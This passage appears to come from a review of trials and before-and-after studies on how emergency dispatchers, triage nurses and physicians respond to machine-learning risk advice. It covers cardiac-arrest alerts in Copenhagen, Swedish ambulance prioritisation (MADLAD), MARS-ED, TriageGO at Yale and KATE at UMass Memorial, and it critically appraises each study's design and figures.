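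Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of 1,110 arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But an alert can only help with an arrest that the model detects and the dispatcher would otherwise miss, and there were few of these. In the control group, where the model had flagged every call but the alerts were hidden, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of arrests, on average 22 seconds after the hidden alert. The model probably also missed many of the arrests that dispatchers missed, although the researchers' other exclusions, such as calls forwarded from another service, may explain part of the gap between 77.5% and 90.5%.

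Blomberg and colleagues sized the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, because the model had beaten dispatchers by 10 points in an earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. The published counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The best single estimate is a gain of 2.6 points, which would mean that the alerts helped dispatchers recognise about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed. The trial is too small to establish that gain or to show that the alerts had no effect.

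### What it would have cost to obey every alert

Of the 2,581 flagged calls in the alert group, 2,122 (82.2%) did not involve a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers therefore had good reason to keep listening before acting on an alert. Alerts averaged only about five a day across the dispatch centre, so any reluctance to follow them is more likely to have arisen because they were often wrong than because there were too many.

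Blomberg and colleagues estimated that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests if they had acted on every alert in both groups. They would also have sent the full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more calls that were not cardiac arrests, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The remaining false alerts, almost two-thirds of all false alerts, concerned calls to which dispatchers had sent the full response anyway. Total emergency dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. In the alert group, dispatchers would also have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

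The researchers concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts and that more education might have helped. They also called for a model with fewer false alerts, a recommendation their figures support better. Whether 28 extra responses are worth one recognised arrest depends on who else needs the ambulances and physicians. A dispatcher who waits a few seconds for more evidence is not obviously making a mistake.

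The trial also did not measure two ways alerts can do harm. The researchers removed false alerts before comparing the groups, so the results do not show whether visible alerts led dispatchers to send more ambulances to people who were not in cardiac arrest. Only flagged calls entered the trial, so the results cannot show whether dispatchers listened less carefully when no alert appeared. The system hid about half of all alerts during the trial, so dispatchers had little reason to be reassured by a blank screen. In routine use they would have more reason, and they might miss more of the cardiac arrests that the system did not flag.

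The trial also had practical weaknesses. Overloaded servers left a quarter of the centre's calls unprocessed. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so what they learned from visible alerts could have affected how they handled calls where no alert was shown. The researchers registered the trial in August 2019, almost a year after it began.

### MADLAD: choosing who gets the next ambulance

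Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied a different decision, which was who should get the next ambulance when several patients are waiting. Their MADLAD trial took place in two Swedish dispatch centres that serve about 499,000 people with at most 32 ambulances. In each centre, two or three nurses answer calls and set each patient's priority with a rule-based questionnaire, and one dispatcher assigns the ambulances. The centres usually keep an ambulance free for the most urgent calls, so the patients who wait are mostly lower-priority ones, who need an ambulance but not lights and sirens. The trial covered moments when at least two such adults were waiting and one ambulance became available.

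The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button to compare them. In about half of these situations, a mark appeared next to the patient with the highest predicted risk, red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low. In the other half, the system stored the scores without showing them. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance. Most of the nurses therefore received the advice through conversation, and the dispatcher and nurses often made the final choice together.

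The model was a gradient-boosted tree model, the same type as KATE. It used the questionnaire answers and the words in the nurses' notes to predict four events:

- an abnormal finding when the ambulance crew first assessed the patient
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens
- treatment by the crew
- admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days

It combined these into one score, giving the most weight to the crew's first assessment. The researchers judged the decisions using a separate measure, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS 2), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS 2 score, based on vital signs taken when the crew arrived. Ties also counted as correct, so choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time.

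Across 1,245 situations, the sickest patient by this measure went first in 68.3% of those with visible advice and 62.5% of those with hidden advice. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). The interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

### What changed in every 100 decisions

Staff chose the patient the model recommended in 80.9% of situations when its advice was visible and 54.0% when it was hidden. Two-thirds of the agreement with visible advice would therefore have occurred anyway.

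The advice moved about 27 of every 100 decisions towards the model, for a net gain of about six correct decisions. The other 21 changes made no net difference. In some, the patients had equal scores, so either choice was correct. In others, the advice corrected one mistake but caused another elsewhere. Where three or more patients were waiting, it could also replace one wrong choice with another.

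Staff do not seem to have followed the model's advice selectively. Spangler and colleagues estimated that following the model every time would have made 72.2% of decisions correct, 9.7 points more than staff achieved without it. Without advice, staff would have chosen a different patient from the model in 46 of every 100 situations, and the advice changed their minds in 27 of those, or 58%. Switching in a random 58% of disagreements would have gained them 58% of the 9.7 points, or about 5.7. They actually gained 5.8, which is close to what the accuracy formula gives when nurses switch equally often to good and bad advice. The estimates are too uncertain to prove that staff could not tell good advice from bad, but they provide no evidence that staff could.

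The confidence colours carried useful information, since following every red mark would have been correct 78.5% of the time and following every orange mark 67.4%. But staff followed 81.7% of the red marks and 80.3% of the orange ones, a difference well within chance. Orange is itself a warning colour and may not have suggested doubt to staff.

Spangler and colleagues treat the 72.2% as a reason to build more trust in such tools. Staff overrode the model in 19 of every 100 situations, and by this estimate they would have made about four more correct decisions if they had followed it. However, the researchers calculated the estimate after the trial, and it is valid only if vital signs are the right test of who needed the ambulance most. NEWS 2 does not measure pain, so a decision to send the ambulance first to a patient in severe pain with normal vital signs would count as wrong.

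Another estimate suggests that if the model's choice had replaced the staff's only when the mark was red, 71.8% of decisions would have been correct, almost as many as with full compliance. Staff saw the orange marks when they made the remaining decisions, so this estimate does not show how well they would have done if the system had shown nothing at low confidence.

### Speed, stability and weaknesses

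The advice also seems to have sped up decisions. The median time from pressing the button to dispatching the ambulance was 96 seconds with visible advice and 202 seconds with hidden advice. The chosen patient's total wait was 29 minutes with visible advice and 32 with hidden advice, although the median wait for all patients in the trial was 45 minutes in both groups. This analysis was unplanned. The mark on the screen may have helped staff settle a difficult choice sooner, but it may also have cut short the conversation in which a nurse would have mentioned something missing from the notes.

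MADLAD ran for 46 months, long enough to look for changes in how staff used the tool. Spangler and colleagues found no significant change in compliance, with the odds of following the advice multiplied by 0.98 each month (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.001). This is only weak evidence that compliance was stable. A monthly factor of 0.98 would reduce the odds by about 60% over the trial, enough to take compliance from 87% to 73%, but the interval also includes practically no change. Decisions made with the advice hidden became neither more nor less accurate over time, so there was no sign that staff had learned from the model or lost skill by using it.

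The main result is fragile. The researchers planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because one researcher needed the study for a doctoral thesis. They filled in missing vital signs with plausible values generated partly at random, and they acknowledge that a different starting number for this random process could change whether the result was statistically significant. They advise against judging the P-value of .047 by a strict cutoff.

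Some dispatchers also appear to have tried to get around the randomisation. The computer should have split the situations about evenly, but it recorded 969 with visible advice and 876 with hidden advice, an imbalance that chance would produce only about three times in 100. Pressing the button again for the same patients kept them in the same group, but adding another patient to the comparison could produce a new draw. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because no ambulance had gone out before the next comparison of the same patients, and 200 of these had hidden advice. This suggests that some dispatchers wanted to see the advice and may have tried again when none appeared. The patients in the two groups still had similar characteristics, so any such attempts probably did not create the main result.

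The trial shows more about decisions than about benefit to patients. The researchers, who had developed the model, measured which patient received the first ambulance and did not establish whether patients recovered better. Nurses had already given all the patients a low priority. Among patients this similar, choosing the wrong one first may often do little harm.

### MARS-ED: a risk score for physicians

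*Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) is the protocol for a trial at the university hospital in Maastricht with adults under the care of internal medicine specialists. The model, RISKINDEX, uses age, sex and at least four routine laboratory results to estimate the chance that a patient will die within 31 days. The trial tested advice on physicians, not nurses, but it is relevant here because the physicians received the advice after they had made up their minds, which the dispatch trials did not test.

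The physician first assessed the patient as usual. A researcher then asked how concerned the physician was, how ill the patient seemed, and whether the patient's death within 31 days would be a surprise. For patients in the intervention group, the researcher also showed the physician the score afterwards, alongside the average risk for people of the same age and sex. The physician said whether the score was higher or lower than expected and whether it called for a change of plan, such as further tests, a different decision about admission, or a consultation with intensive care. The score appeared after about two hours, according to the trial's registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Machine Learning for Risk Stratification in the Emergency Department (MARS-ED)*.

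ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports results for 1,303 patients. Physicians saw the score for 644 of them and changed the plan for one. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each. The trial was too small to detect modest effects on most of these outcomes, but large enough to measure how often plans changed. With one change in 644, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.9%, which is below the 2% difference that Van Dam and colleagues had planned for.

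The physicians almost always ignored the score, although its area under the curve was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for their own ratings of concern and 0.76 for their ratings of severity. The score was higher than they expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%, about 330 patients in all, but they acted on the difference only once. In a subgroup that also rated the score's added value, the median rating was 2.

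### Why staff followed some advice and not other advice

| | Copenhagen | MADLAD | MARS-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the advice | Dispatchers, 70% of them nurses | An ambulance dispatcher, who then conferred with nurses | Physicians |
| What appeared | An alert for cardiac arrest | A mark on the patient at highest risk | The risk of death within 31 days |
| When it appeared | During the call | Just before the choice | After a preliminary plan |
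| What following it required | An ambulance and a physician's vehicle | Sending the free ambulance to that patient | Changing the plan |
| Result with and without advice | 93.1% and 90.5% of arrests recognised | Model's patient chosen in 80.9% and 54.0% of situations | 1 of 644 plans changed |

The two dispatch trials differ less than their P-values suggest. Advice raised the share of correct decisions by 2.6 percentage points in Copenhagen and 5.8 in Sweden. The 3.2-point difference has a standard error of about 3.4, so the advice may have helped equally in both places. The contrast with MARS-ED is much more certain, because chance cannot explain why advice changed 27 decisions in 100 in one trial and fewer than one in 100 in another.

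The two dispatch trials also had similar room for improvement. Copenhagen's dispatchers would have gained 9.5 points by following every correct alert, and the Swedish staff would have gained 9.7 by always following the model. Neither trial could have found more than a modest effect, however well staff used the advice. The room for improvement in MARS-ED is unknown. A better forecast of who will die improves treatment only if a different plan would help, and the trial had no independent standard for which plans were right.

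Timing could explain much of the MARS-ED result. The physicians had examined the patient, settled on a plan and told a researcher how worried they were before they saw the score, so acting on it meant changing a decision they had already made. The Swedish mark appeared before the dispatcher and nurses had discussed the patients. But the alerts in Copenhagen also came early, before most dispatchers had recognised the arrest, and they had little effect, so early advice is not enough on its own. To isolate the effect of timing, a trial would need to show the same score to some physicians before they made a plan and to others afterwards.

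False alarms can explain hesitation in Copenhagen but not in Maastricht, where the tool gave a score and raised no alarms. The Swedish tool could mark the wrong patient, but it could not cause an unneeded ambulance to be sent. Accuracy is an even poorer guide to a tool's influence. In MADLAD, the areas under the curve for the model's four predictions ranged from 0.583 to 0.746, well below the 0.84 for the Maastricht score, which physicians disregarded.

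The forced choice between patients is the explanation that best fits the Swedish result. An ambulance was about to leave, and dispatchers only had to decide where to send it. Following the model's mark used no extra resources and did not require anyone to admit a mistake. Staff probably had no strong preference in many of these situations, since on their own they beat a random choice by only about seven points. Dispatchers also decided when to use the tool, and were told not to use it when location or conditions at the scene would settle the choice. Those are the cases in which they would have had most reason to override the model. The 80.9% is therefore a compliance rate for close calls in which a dispatcher had asked for a comparison.

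It may also matter whether advice points to a particular action, as a mark on one of two patients does but a 31-day risk of death does not. Two studies of other tools support this explanation, although neither tested triage levels. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) describes RAPIDx AI, a trial of decision support for suspected heart conditions in 12 Australian hospitals. The tool increased the use of recommended drugs and improved the selection of patients for further heart investigation, but it did not reduce heart attacks, unplanned readmissions or deaths from heart disease within six months. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* highlights a tool that flags patients likely to need an electrocardiogram soon after triage. Staff missed fewer electrocardiograms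 when they used it.

None of the trials varied these features one at a time, so the explanations remain partly guesswork. Triage nurses make both kinds of decision. Choosing which of two level 3 patients gets the next free bed closely resembles the Swedish decision. Assigning a level to a single patient differs more, because the nurse may already have a firm opinion and no second patient forces a choice. The figure of 27 decisions in 100 is therefore a poor basis for predicting what nurses will do when they see a suggested ESI level.

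### The Istanbul trial of 18,000 patients

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a much larger study, which took place at the triage desk. It compared three ways of triaging adults at a busy state hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in 2024. Nurses triaged 6,000 patients with the ESI, 6,000 with the Manchester Triage System (a five-level method based on flowcharts) and 6,000 with Infermedica, a commercial tool. With Infermedica, the nurse entered the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms and answered follow-up questions, and the software then recommended a category.

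The reported benefits are very large. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes for a doctor with Infermedica, 25 with the ESI and 35 with the Manchester system. Complications occurred in 4.4%, 7.2% and 10.3% of patients respectively. After statistical adjustment, the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system.

Even if these figures were sound, they would not show how nurses respond to advice. The study compares whole triage systems, one of which includes a model, and reports neither an agreement rate nor a count of overrides. Boğa writes that "nurses were directed to use the system assigned to them" but does not say whether they could overrule its recommendation, although the paper recommends that hospitals give clinicians that power.

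There are also strong reasons to doubt the figures. Boğa describes the patients as randomised but repeatedly calls the study observational. The study left out people who came back during the 23 days, whom the hospital could identify only afterwards, so it is unclear how patients could have been randomly assigned to a system on arrival. Boğa also sorted patients into good, moderate and poor risk by their vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnosis, supposedly with the same definitions throughout. Yet 20.0% of the Manchester group were at poor risk, compared with 9.9% of the Infermedica group. With 6,000 patients in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of even two points. Either the Manchester patients were sicker to begin with, in which case more of them would have died whichever system the nurses used, or the triage system affected the risk category.

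Other details of the study are inconsistent or implausible. Two doctors looked for triage errors in 300 records per group, but the paper's table gives the errors as counts out of 6,000. Satisfaction scores range from 8 to 10 with Infermedica and from 6 to 8 with the Manchester system, so among thousands of patients, nobody in the Infermedica group gave a lower score than anyone in the Manchester group. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit, on the understanding that it involved nothing beyond standard care. But the hospital's standard was a three-colour system, which was not among the three systems Boğa compared. Because of these problems, the study should carry little weight despite its size.

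### Kaiser Permanente's trial in 21 hospitals

A trial led by Dana Sax, whose team measured undertriage in the Californian hospitals described earlier, could provide much better evidence about nurses. The NIH RePORTER grant summary, *Improving safety and quality of emergency care*, describes a stepped-wedge, cluster-randomised trial in 21 hospital emergency departments and one free-standing department. All the departments start without the tool and eventually receive it, in random order. During the rollout, researchers can compare departments that have the tool with those still waiting for it.

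The models predict critical illness, hospital admission and suitability for the fast stream. Here, patients are suitable for the fast stream if they need fewer than two kinds of resource, are not admitted and have no critical outcome. The team plans to turn the predicted probabilities into recommended triage categories and show them in the electronic health record. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, by AHRQ, the American agency that funds the work, says nurses should also see the patient's individual risks, in a form that depends on staff feedback. The models will draw on earlier diagnoses, medicines and hospital stays, which a nurse may have no time to look up.

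The main outcomes are how quickly critically ill patients receive care, how well nurses identify patients for the fast stream, and how long patients stay. The first is closer to a benefit for patients than any outcome in MADLAD. The team will also check for differences by race, gender and socioeconomic status. In earlier work, they found that Black patients had 20% greater odds of mistriage than White patients. Kaiser Permanente's *Improving safety and quality of emergency care* adds a pilot in two departments before the trial and a study of whether nurses accept the tool.

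Assigning whole departments avoids a weakness of the three earlier trials, in which the same people worked with and without advice. However, 22 departments is a small number to randomise, however many patients they treat. Because departments receive the tool at different times, the analysis also has to separate its effect from other changes over the same months, such as new staff or a bad influenza season. Unless the system also stores recommendations, hidden from nurses, in the departments still waiting for the tool, the trial could show that care became faster without showing how many triage decisions the advice changed.

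The project list for the second quarter of 2026 in Kaiser Permanente's *Research and Academics in Emergency Medicine* (2026) gives the trial's status as "undertaking data collection" but does not specify whether any department has begun to show nurses the recommendations. Funding runs until July 2028. The list also includes a separate project to build and pilot two other tools at the Oakland hospital. One gives triage nurses a short summary of the patient's history and risks. The other shows each waiting patient's risk of admission so that staff can decide whom to move to a room first, a choice between patients much like the one in MADLAD.

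## Before-and-after studies of hospitals that adopted triage advice

Some hospitals already show triage nurses a suggested level for every patient. Most of the evidence on the effects comes from comparing the months before a tool's launch with the months after it. Unlike the dispatch trials, these comparisons concern a nurse assigning a level to a single patient, and they cover many more patients. But they have no group like MADLAD's in which the advice was hidden, because once a tool is in use, nurses see its advice for every patient. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, describes the effect of such tools on patients' outcomes as still poorly defined.

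### TriageGO in three Yale emergency departments

The most detailed of these studies is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025). Three emergency departments in Yale's health system began using TriageGO on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared visits in the 180 days before each launch with visits in the 180 days after it, 174,648 in total. Nurses saw the tool's recommendation, recorded whether they agreed and then assigned a triage level themselves.

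| | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Assigned to level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Assigned to level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Assigned to level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients assigned to level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Emergency-surgery patients assigned to level 1 or 2 | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The biggest change was at the low end of the scale, where nurses put 12,366 more patients in levels 4 and 5. They put 4,478 fewer in level 3. The number in levels 1 and 2 barely changed, from 22,769 to 22,721, so their percentage fell mostly because the total number of patients rose.

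The most encouraging result is the improvement for critical-care patients, meaning those who went to intensive care or died in hospital. Nurses gave a high triage level to about four more in every 100 of these patients, while giving one to a smaller share of patients overall. This suggests that nurses had become better at distinguishing critical-care patients from others. About 17 in 100 critical-care patients were still first assigned to level 3 or lower.

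Patients who needed emergency surgery did not benefit in the same way. Fewer than half were given a high triage level before the launch, and the share fell by two percentage points afterwards, which may be due to chance. TriageGO predicts emergency surgery separately, so either its predictions rarely passed the threshold for level 2 or nurses did not act on them. Someone with appendicitis may need an operation within hours but still have fairly normal vital signs at triage.

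Care also became faster. *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), a Becker's Hospital Review page promoting a webinar about the research, reports that the time to initial care fell by 33%. Levin and colleagues report that the median stay fell by 19 minutes, and they attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. Sources differ on how much sooner critically ill patients received care. The webinar page gives a decrease of 17.3% and a figure of 58 minutes, while *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a ZDNET article about the study, reports that high-acuity patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. The two sources may be measuring different parts of the visit.

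The researchers did not follow patients beyond the emergency department, so they could not tell whether anyone recovered better. The tool's manufacturer funded the work. According to a disclosure in ACEP Now, Johns Hopkins University is entitled to royalties from the tool, as are Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who helped develop it there.

### What else changed between 2021 and 2023

Two consecutive 180-day periods fall in opposite halves of the year. If the first department launched on 19 May 2021, the earliest date that Levin and colleagues give, its "before" period began in November 2020 and included a pandemic winter, when many people with minor complaints were avoiding hospitals. A department that launched on 4 April 2023, the latest date, would also have had a winter before and a summer after. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could have affected the results.

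The change in patients could have been large enough to affect the results. The departments had 7,840 more visits after the launches. If all of these came from people with minor complaints whom nurses would have put in level 4 or 5 anyway, the low-acuity share would have risen from 23.9% to 30.4% with no change in how nurses made decisions. That is more than half of the observed increase. Because people with minor complaints leave sooner, the median stay would also have fallen by roughly 25 minutes, judging by the published spread of stays, without anyone being treated faster.

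That case is extreme, and the researchers did adjust length of stay for differences they could measure. Even the extreme case leaves about 4,500 additional low-acuity assignments unexplained. The tool is the obvious explanation for many of them, because the changes fit what it calculates. TriageGO uses age directly, and after the launches older patients made up more of the high-acuity group and younger patients more of the low-acuity group. Shortness of breath also became more common in the high-acuity group, and chest pain in the low-acuity group.

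The three departments also launched the tool on different dates, so a single event, such as the end of a pandemic wave, could not easily explain the change at each one. But each department may have hired staff, opened a fast-stream area or trained its nurses around the time of its launch. The researchers would have needed to observe similar departments without the tool over the same months to separate its effect from such changes.

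A Canadian study shows why a shift in triage levels is weak evidence of faster care. McLeod (2021), in *Influence of electronic triage decision-support on hospital admission, left without being seen*, studied eCTAS, a tool Ontario introduced to help nurses use the five-level Canadian triage scale. The study covered 354,176 visits to 31 departments and compared the same six months in consecutive years to avoid seasonal differences. Nurses assigned fewer patients to levels 2 and 3 and more to levels 1 and 4. Yet patients waited about as long as before to see a doctor, and the share who left without being seen rose from 2.8% to 3.0%. A larger share of patients in levels 3 and 4 were admitted, and McLeod could not establish whether the new levels were appropriate.

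The Ontario tool is not TriageGO, so its disappointing results do not refute Yale's. But they show that moving patients to less urgent triage levels does not necessarily shorten waits. To shorten waits, a department also has to treat low-acuity patients in a separate, quicker stream with enough staff and space for them.

### Why nurses who agreed with the tool did better

Taylor and colleagues also grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses with high agreement rates generally outperformed the tool alone, while those with low agreement rates always did worse. This result could arise in several ways, so it does not by itself justify encouraging nurses to follow the advice.

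The high-agreement nurses may have used the advice well. To be more accurate than the tool, a nurse has to disagree with it sometimes and be right in most of those cases. If so, the best nurses followed the tool's good advice, rejected some of its bad advice and were more accurate than they would have been alone.

But the pattern would also appear if no nurse looked at the screen. Suppose the tool is right for 76% of patients, one nurse is right for 80% and another for 50%, and their errors are independent of the tool's. The better nurse will match the tool's correct answer for 61 patients in 100, and the weaker nurse for 38. Even if each nurse made the same mistake as the tool whenever both were wrong, total agreement would be 66% and 50%. The better nurse therefore agrees with the tool more often and is more accurate than it, while the weaker nurse agrees less often and is less accurate,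 although the advice has influenced neither. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, writing that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision-support tool).

Differences between patients could also contribute. A nurse who mostly sees sprained ankles and obvious emergencies will tend to agree with the tool and be right. A colleague who sees more elderly patients with vague abdominal pain will agree with it less often and be right less often. This could explain why one group of nurses outperformed another, but it could explain why a group outperformed the tool only if the researchers compared the nurses' results on their own patients with the tool's results on all patients.

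The measure of success also favours nurses who agree with TriageGO, because it is based on the events TriageGO predicts. Taylor and colleagues judged nurses by whether they gave high triage levels to patients who later needed critical care, surgery or admission. Some nurses who agreed with TriageGO less often may have been responding to dangers that these outcomes do not capture, such as a severe allergic reaction in a patient who recovers and goes home.

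Records from before the launch could help separate these explanations. TriageGO uses information that nurses already entered, so researchers could calculate what it would have recommended for each earlier patient. If the nurses who later agreed with the tool most often had already matched its recommendations more often than their colleagues, and had already been more accurate, the tool probably did not make them better. If they improved more than their colleagues after the launch, that would strengthen the case that they used the advice well.

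Taylor and colleagues conclude that it is critical to keep humans in charge of the decision. The results for high-agreement nurses are consistent with this, since triage would have been less accurate by the study's measure if the tool's decisions had replaced theirs. By the same measure, low-agreement nurses would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the recommendation. The study therefore does not support a single rule for all nurses, and a hospital cannot safely use the agreement rate to decide which nurses to trust.

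### What a hospital gains when nurses follow the tool

Levin and colleagues used the Yale data to estimate the financial value of faster triage. After excluding patients who left early, they found that visits rose by 9.6% and revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million. Three of the authors work for Danaher Diagnostics, and a fourth works for Radiometer, another Danaher company.

The estimated profit depends on how Levin and colleagues counted costs. For a hospital manager, most costs stay the same however many patients arrive, because the department has to be staffed and equipped day and night. With 70% of costs treated as fixed in this way, the hospitals kept $12.6 million of the new revenue. Public policy analysts usually assign the same average cost to every visit, and by that method the gain was $0.9 million.

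Both figures are based on the assumption that the tool made all the additional visits possible. But in their own model, Levin and colleagues assume that a 5% improvement in efficiency creates room for about 5% more patients. The adjusted fall in length of stay at Yale was 5%, so the tool could account for only about half of the 9.6% rise in visits. The rest may have come from patients returning after the pandemic, and the researchers acknowledge that any such confounding would affect their estimates.

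The analysis is more useful as an account of a hospital's incentives. A busy department earns more if it can treat more patients with the same staff, and shorter stays make room for them. Much of that room comes from nurses accepting level 4 or 5 for patients they would otherwise have put in level 3. A hospital may therefore want nurses to agree with the tool even when the evidence is unclear on whether their overrides are good or bad. Levin and colleagues estimate that if a department gets 5% more efficient and has patients waiting to fill the space, the hospital could pay up to $66.02 per visit for the tool before losing money. If no additional patients come, the limit drops to $8.00, and only if the hospital can cut overtime or temporary staff.

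### Johns Hopkins: advice with feedback

Johns Hopkins has used this tool the longest. Hinson and Levin report in ACEP Now that their institution replaced the ESI with it in 2017. They write that nurses now identify critically ill patients more reliably, that these patients wait less, and that fewer patients are assigned to level 3, with no increase in risk or length of stay for low-acuity patients. These changes are in the same direction as Yale's, but Hinson and Levin have a financial interest in the tool.

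Hinson explains in Brooks's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* (2024) that most hospitals let nurses who use the tool go only one level above or below its recommendation. If the tool suggests level 4 for a patient whom the nurse would put in level 2, the most urgent level the nurse can record is level 3, which has the longest waits. The rule may prevent some careless overrides, but it also blocks the nurse's preferred level when the nurse and the tool disagree most. This makes the recorded level a poorer guide to what the nurse thought.

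Johns Hopkins also uses records of patient outcomes to help nurses learn. Triage nurses seldom hear about these outcomes otherwise, so the feedback could teach them which of the tool's recommendations to doubt.

It also makes the tool's own effect harder to identify. If triage improved at Johns Hopkins after 2017, nurses may have benefited from the advice, from the feedback or from both. Hospitals can give feedback without a model. Chris Dellinger, then president of the Emergency Nurses Association, told Brooks that she reviews several charts with her triage nurses every month. A study that gave some departments feedback alone and others feedback with advice could show how much the model adds.

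### UMass Memorial's account of KATE

UMass Memorial Health, a hospital system in Massachusetts, began piloting KATE at two campuses in February 2023 and later extended it to its other emergency departments. The published results come from the hospital system itself. Ken Shanahan, a nurse who directs emergency medicine there, said in TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* that the accuracy of ESI levels had risen from about 55% to between 65% and 70%. He also said that fewer patients left without being seen and that staff filed fewer risk reports about triage.

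The rise in accuracy is plausible because KATE was more accurate than nurses in its original test, so nurses who accepted some of its good advice could reach the accuracy Shanahan describes. But Shanahan does not give the number of patients or explain how the hospital decided which triage levels were correct. If the hospital used KATE's output as the standard, the figure would measure agreement with KATE and would rise whenever nurses followed its advice, even when that advice was wrong. The hospital was also running other projects to improve the emergency department at the time, which could have reduced the number of patients who left.

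Some of the benefit may come from the information KATE shows the nurse rather than from the triage level it suggests. Shanahan gives the example of a patient who arrives with a fever and does not mention having sickle cell disease, which can make a fever dangerous. KATE can find the condition in the record and flag it. It also flags data entry errors so that nurses can correct them before a doctor sees the patient.

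UMass Memorial had to address nurses' worries before they would use KATE, its triage tool. *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that nurses feared managers would use the tool to punish them, and that the hospital involved union representatives early. Managers assured the union that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding KATE.

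Shanahan also recalls a nurse who disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that KATE had detected something the nurse had missed. Such a case can increase trust in a tool, but it is poor evidence that the trust is justified. KATE suggests a triage level and does not predict seizures, and people are less likely to remember the patients it rated too high who waited without incident. A nurse who trusts the tool more after one dramatic case may also follow it when it is wrong.

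### When people often change the software's recommendation

At Yale, agreement with a tool was associated with better performance. But in two studies of older, rule-based software, people departed from a recommendation with apparently good results.

Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026), in *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, studied a Mayo Clinic telephone line. Nurses there use software with written protocols to advise callers whether to go to an emergency department, see a doctor within a few days or stay at home. From October 2020, nurses could ask an emergency physician for a second opinion, and managers encouraged them to do so when the software recommended immediate care. The physicians usually relied on the nurse's description and rarely spoke to the patient.

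The physicians agreed with the software in 56% of 15,196 consultations, chose something less urgent in 34% and chose something more urgent in 10%. Nurses decided which calls to refer, and the line now handles more than 400,000 calls a year, so these consultations are a small and unusual selection and do not show that the software was wrong for 44% of callers. The software is also cautious by design, and most of the consultations began with a recommendation of immediate care, which left physicians more room to lower the urgency than to raise it.

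Patients' later use of hospital care suggests that the physicians' changes were not arbitrary. Of the patients they downgraded, 32.1% came to one of the health system's emergency departments within 72 hours, compared with 72.7% of those they upgraded. Fogelson and colleagues' counts show that about 2.5% of all downgraded patients were then admitted, kept for observation or transferred to another hospital, compared with 6.8% of all upgraded patients and 7.0% of patients for whom the physician agreed with the software.

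The comparison is flawed because patients whom a physician advises to stay at home are less likely to come in and be admitted. Fogelson and colleagues did not look for deaths, intensive-care admissions or missed diagnoses, and they could not see visits to other health systems. The study therefore shows that physicians often moved patients away from the emergency department, but it does not show that this was safe. The overrides it studied were also made by physicians. The nurses' role was to recognise when the software's answer needed checking, and nobody measured how well they did that.

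The other study, summarised in Physician's Weekly, covers nurses' overrides at a large Canadian emergency department where software calculated each patient's triage level and the nurse could change it. Nurses changed 19,566 of 229,744 levels (8.5%), mostly to a more urgent one. Among the patients whose level was changed, those the nurses put in levels 4 and 5 had fewer hospital admissions, intensive-care consultations and deaths than those the software had put there. Those the nurses put in levels 1 and 2 had these outcomes at least as often as those the software had put there.

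The nurses seem to have spotted some seriously ill patients whom the software would have left waiting. But a more urgent level may itself lead to more consultations and admissions, which would make the nurses' judgment look better than it was. The result also covers only the cases in which nurses overrode the software. In the other 91.5%, some nurses may have accepted a wrong level that they would not have chosen themselves, and a study of overrides cannot detect those mistakes.

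### Racial disparities: projections and observations

Advice could also affect some groups of patients differently from others. In the Californian data described earlier, Black patients had an 18.5% greater relative risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% greater relative risk of overtriage (Brooks, *Triage*, 2024). Dana Sax, who led that research, suspects that more objective methods and better access to patients' medical histories would make triage fairer. This is a projection, because her team had not yet shown the advice to nurses.

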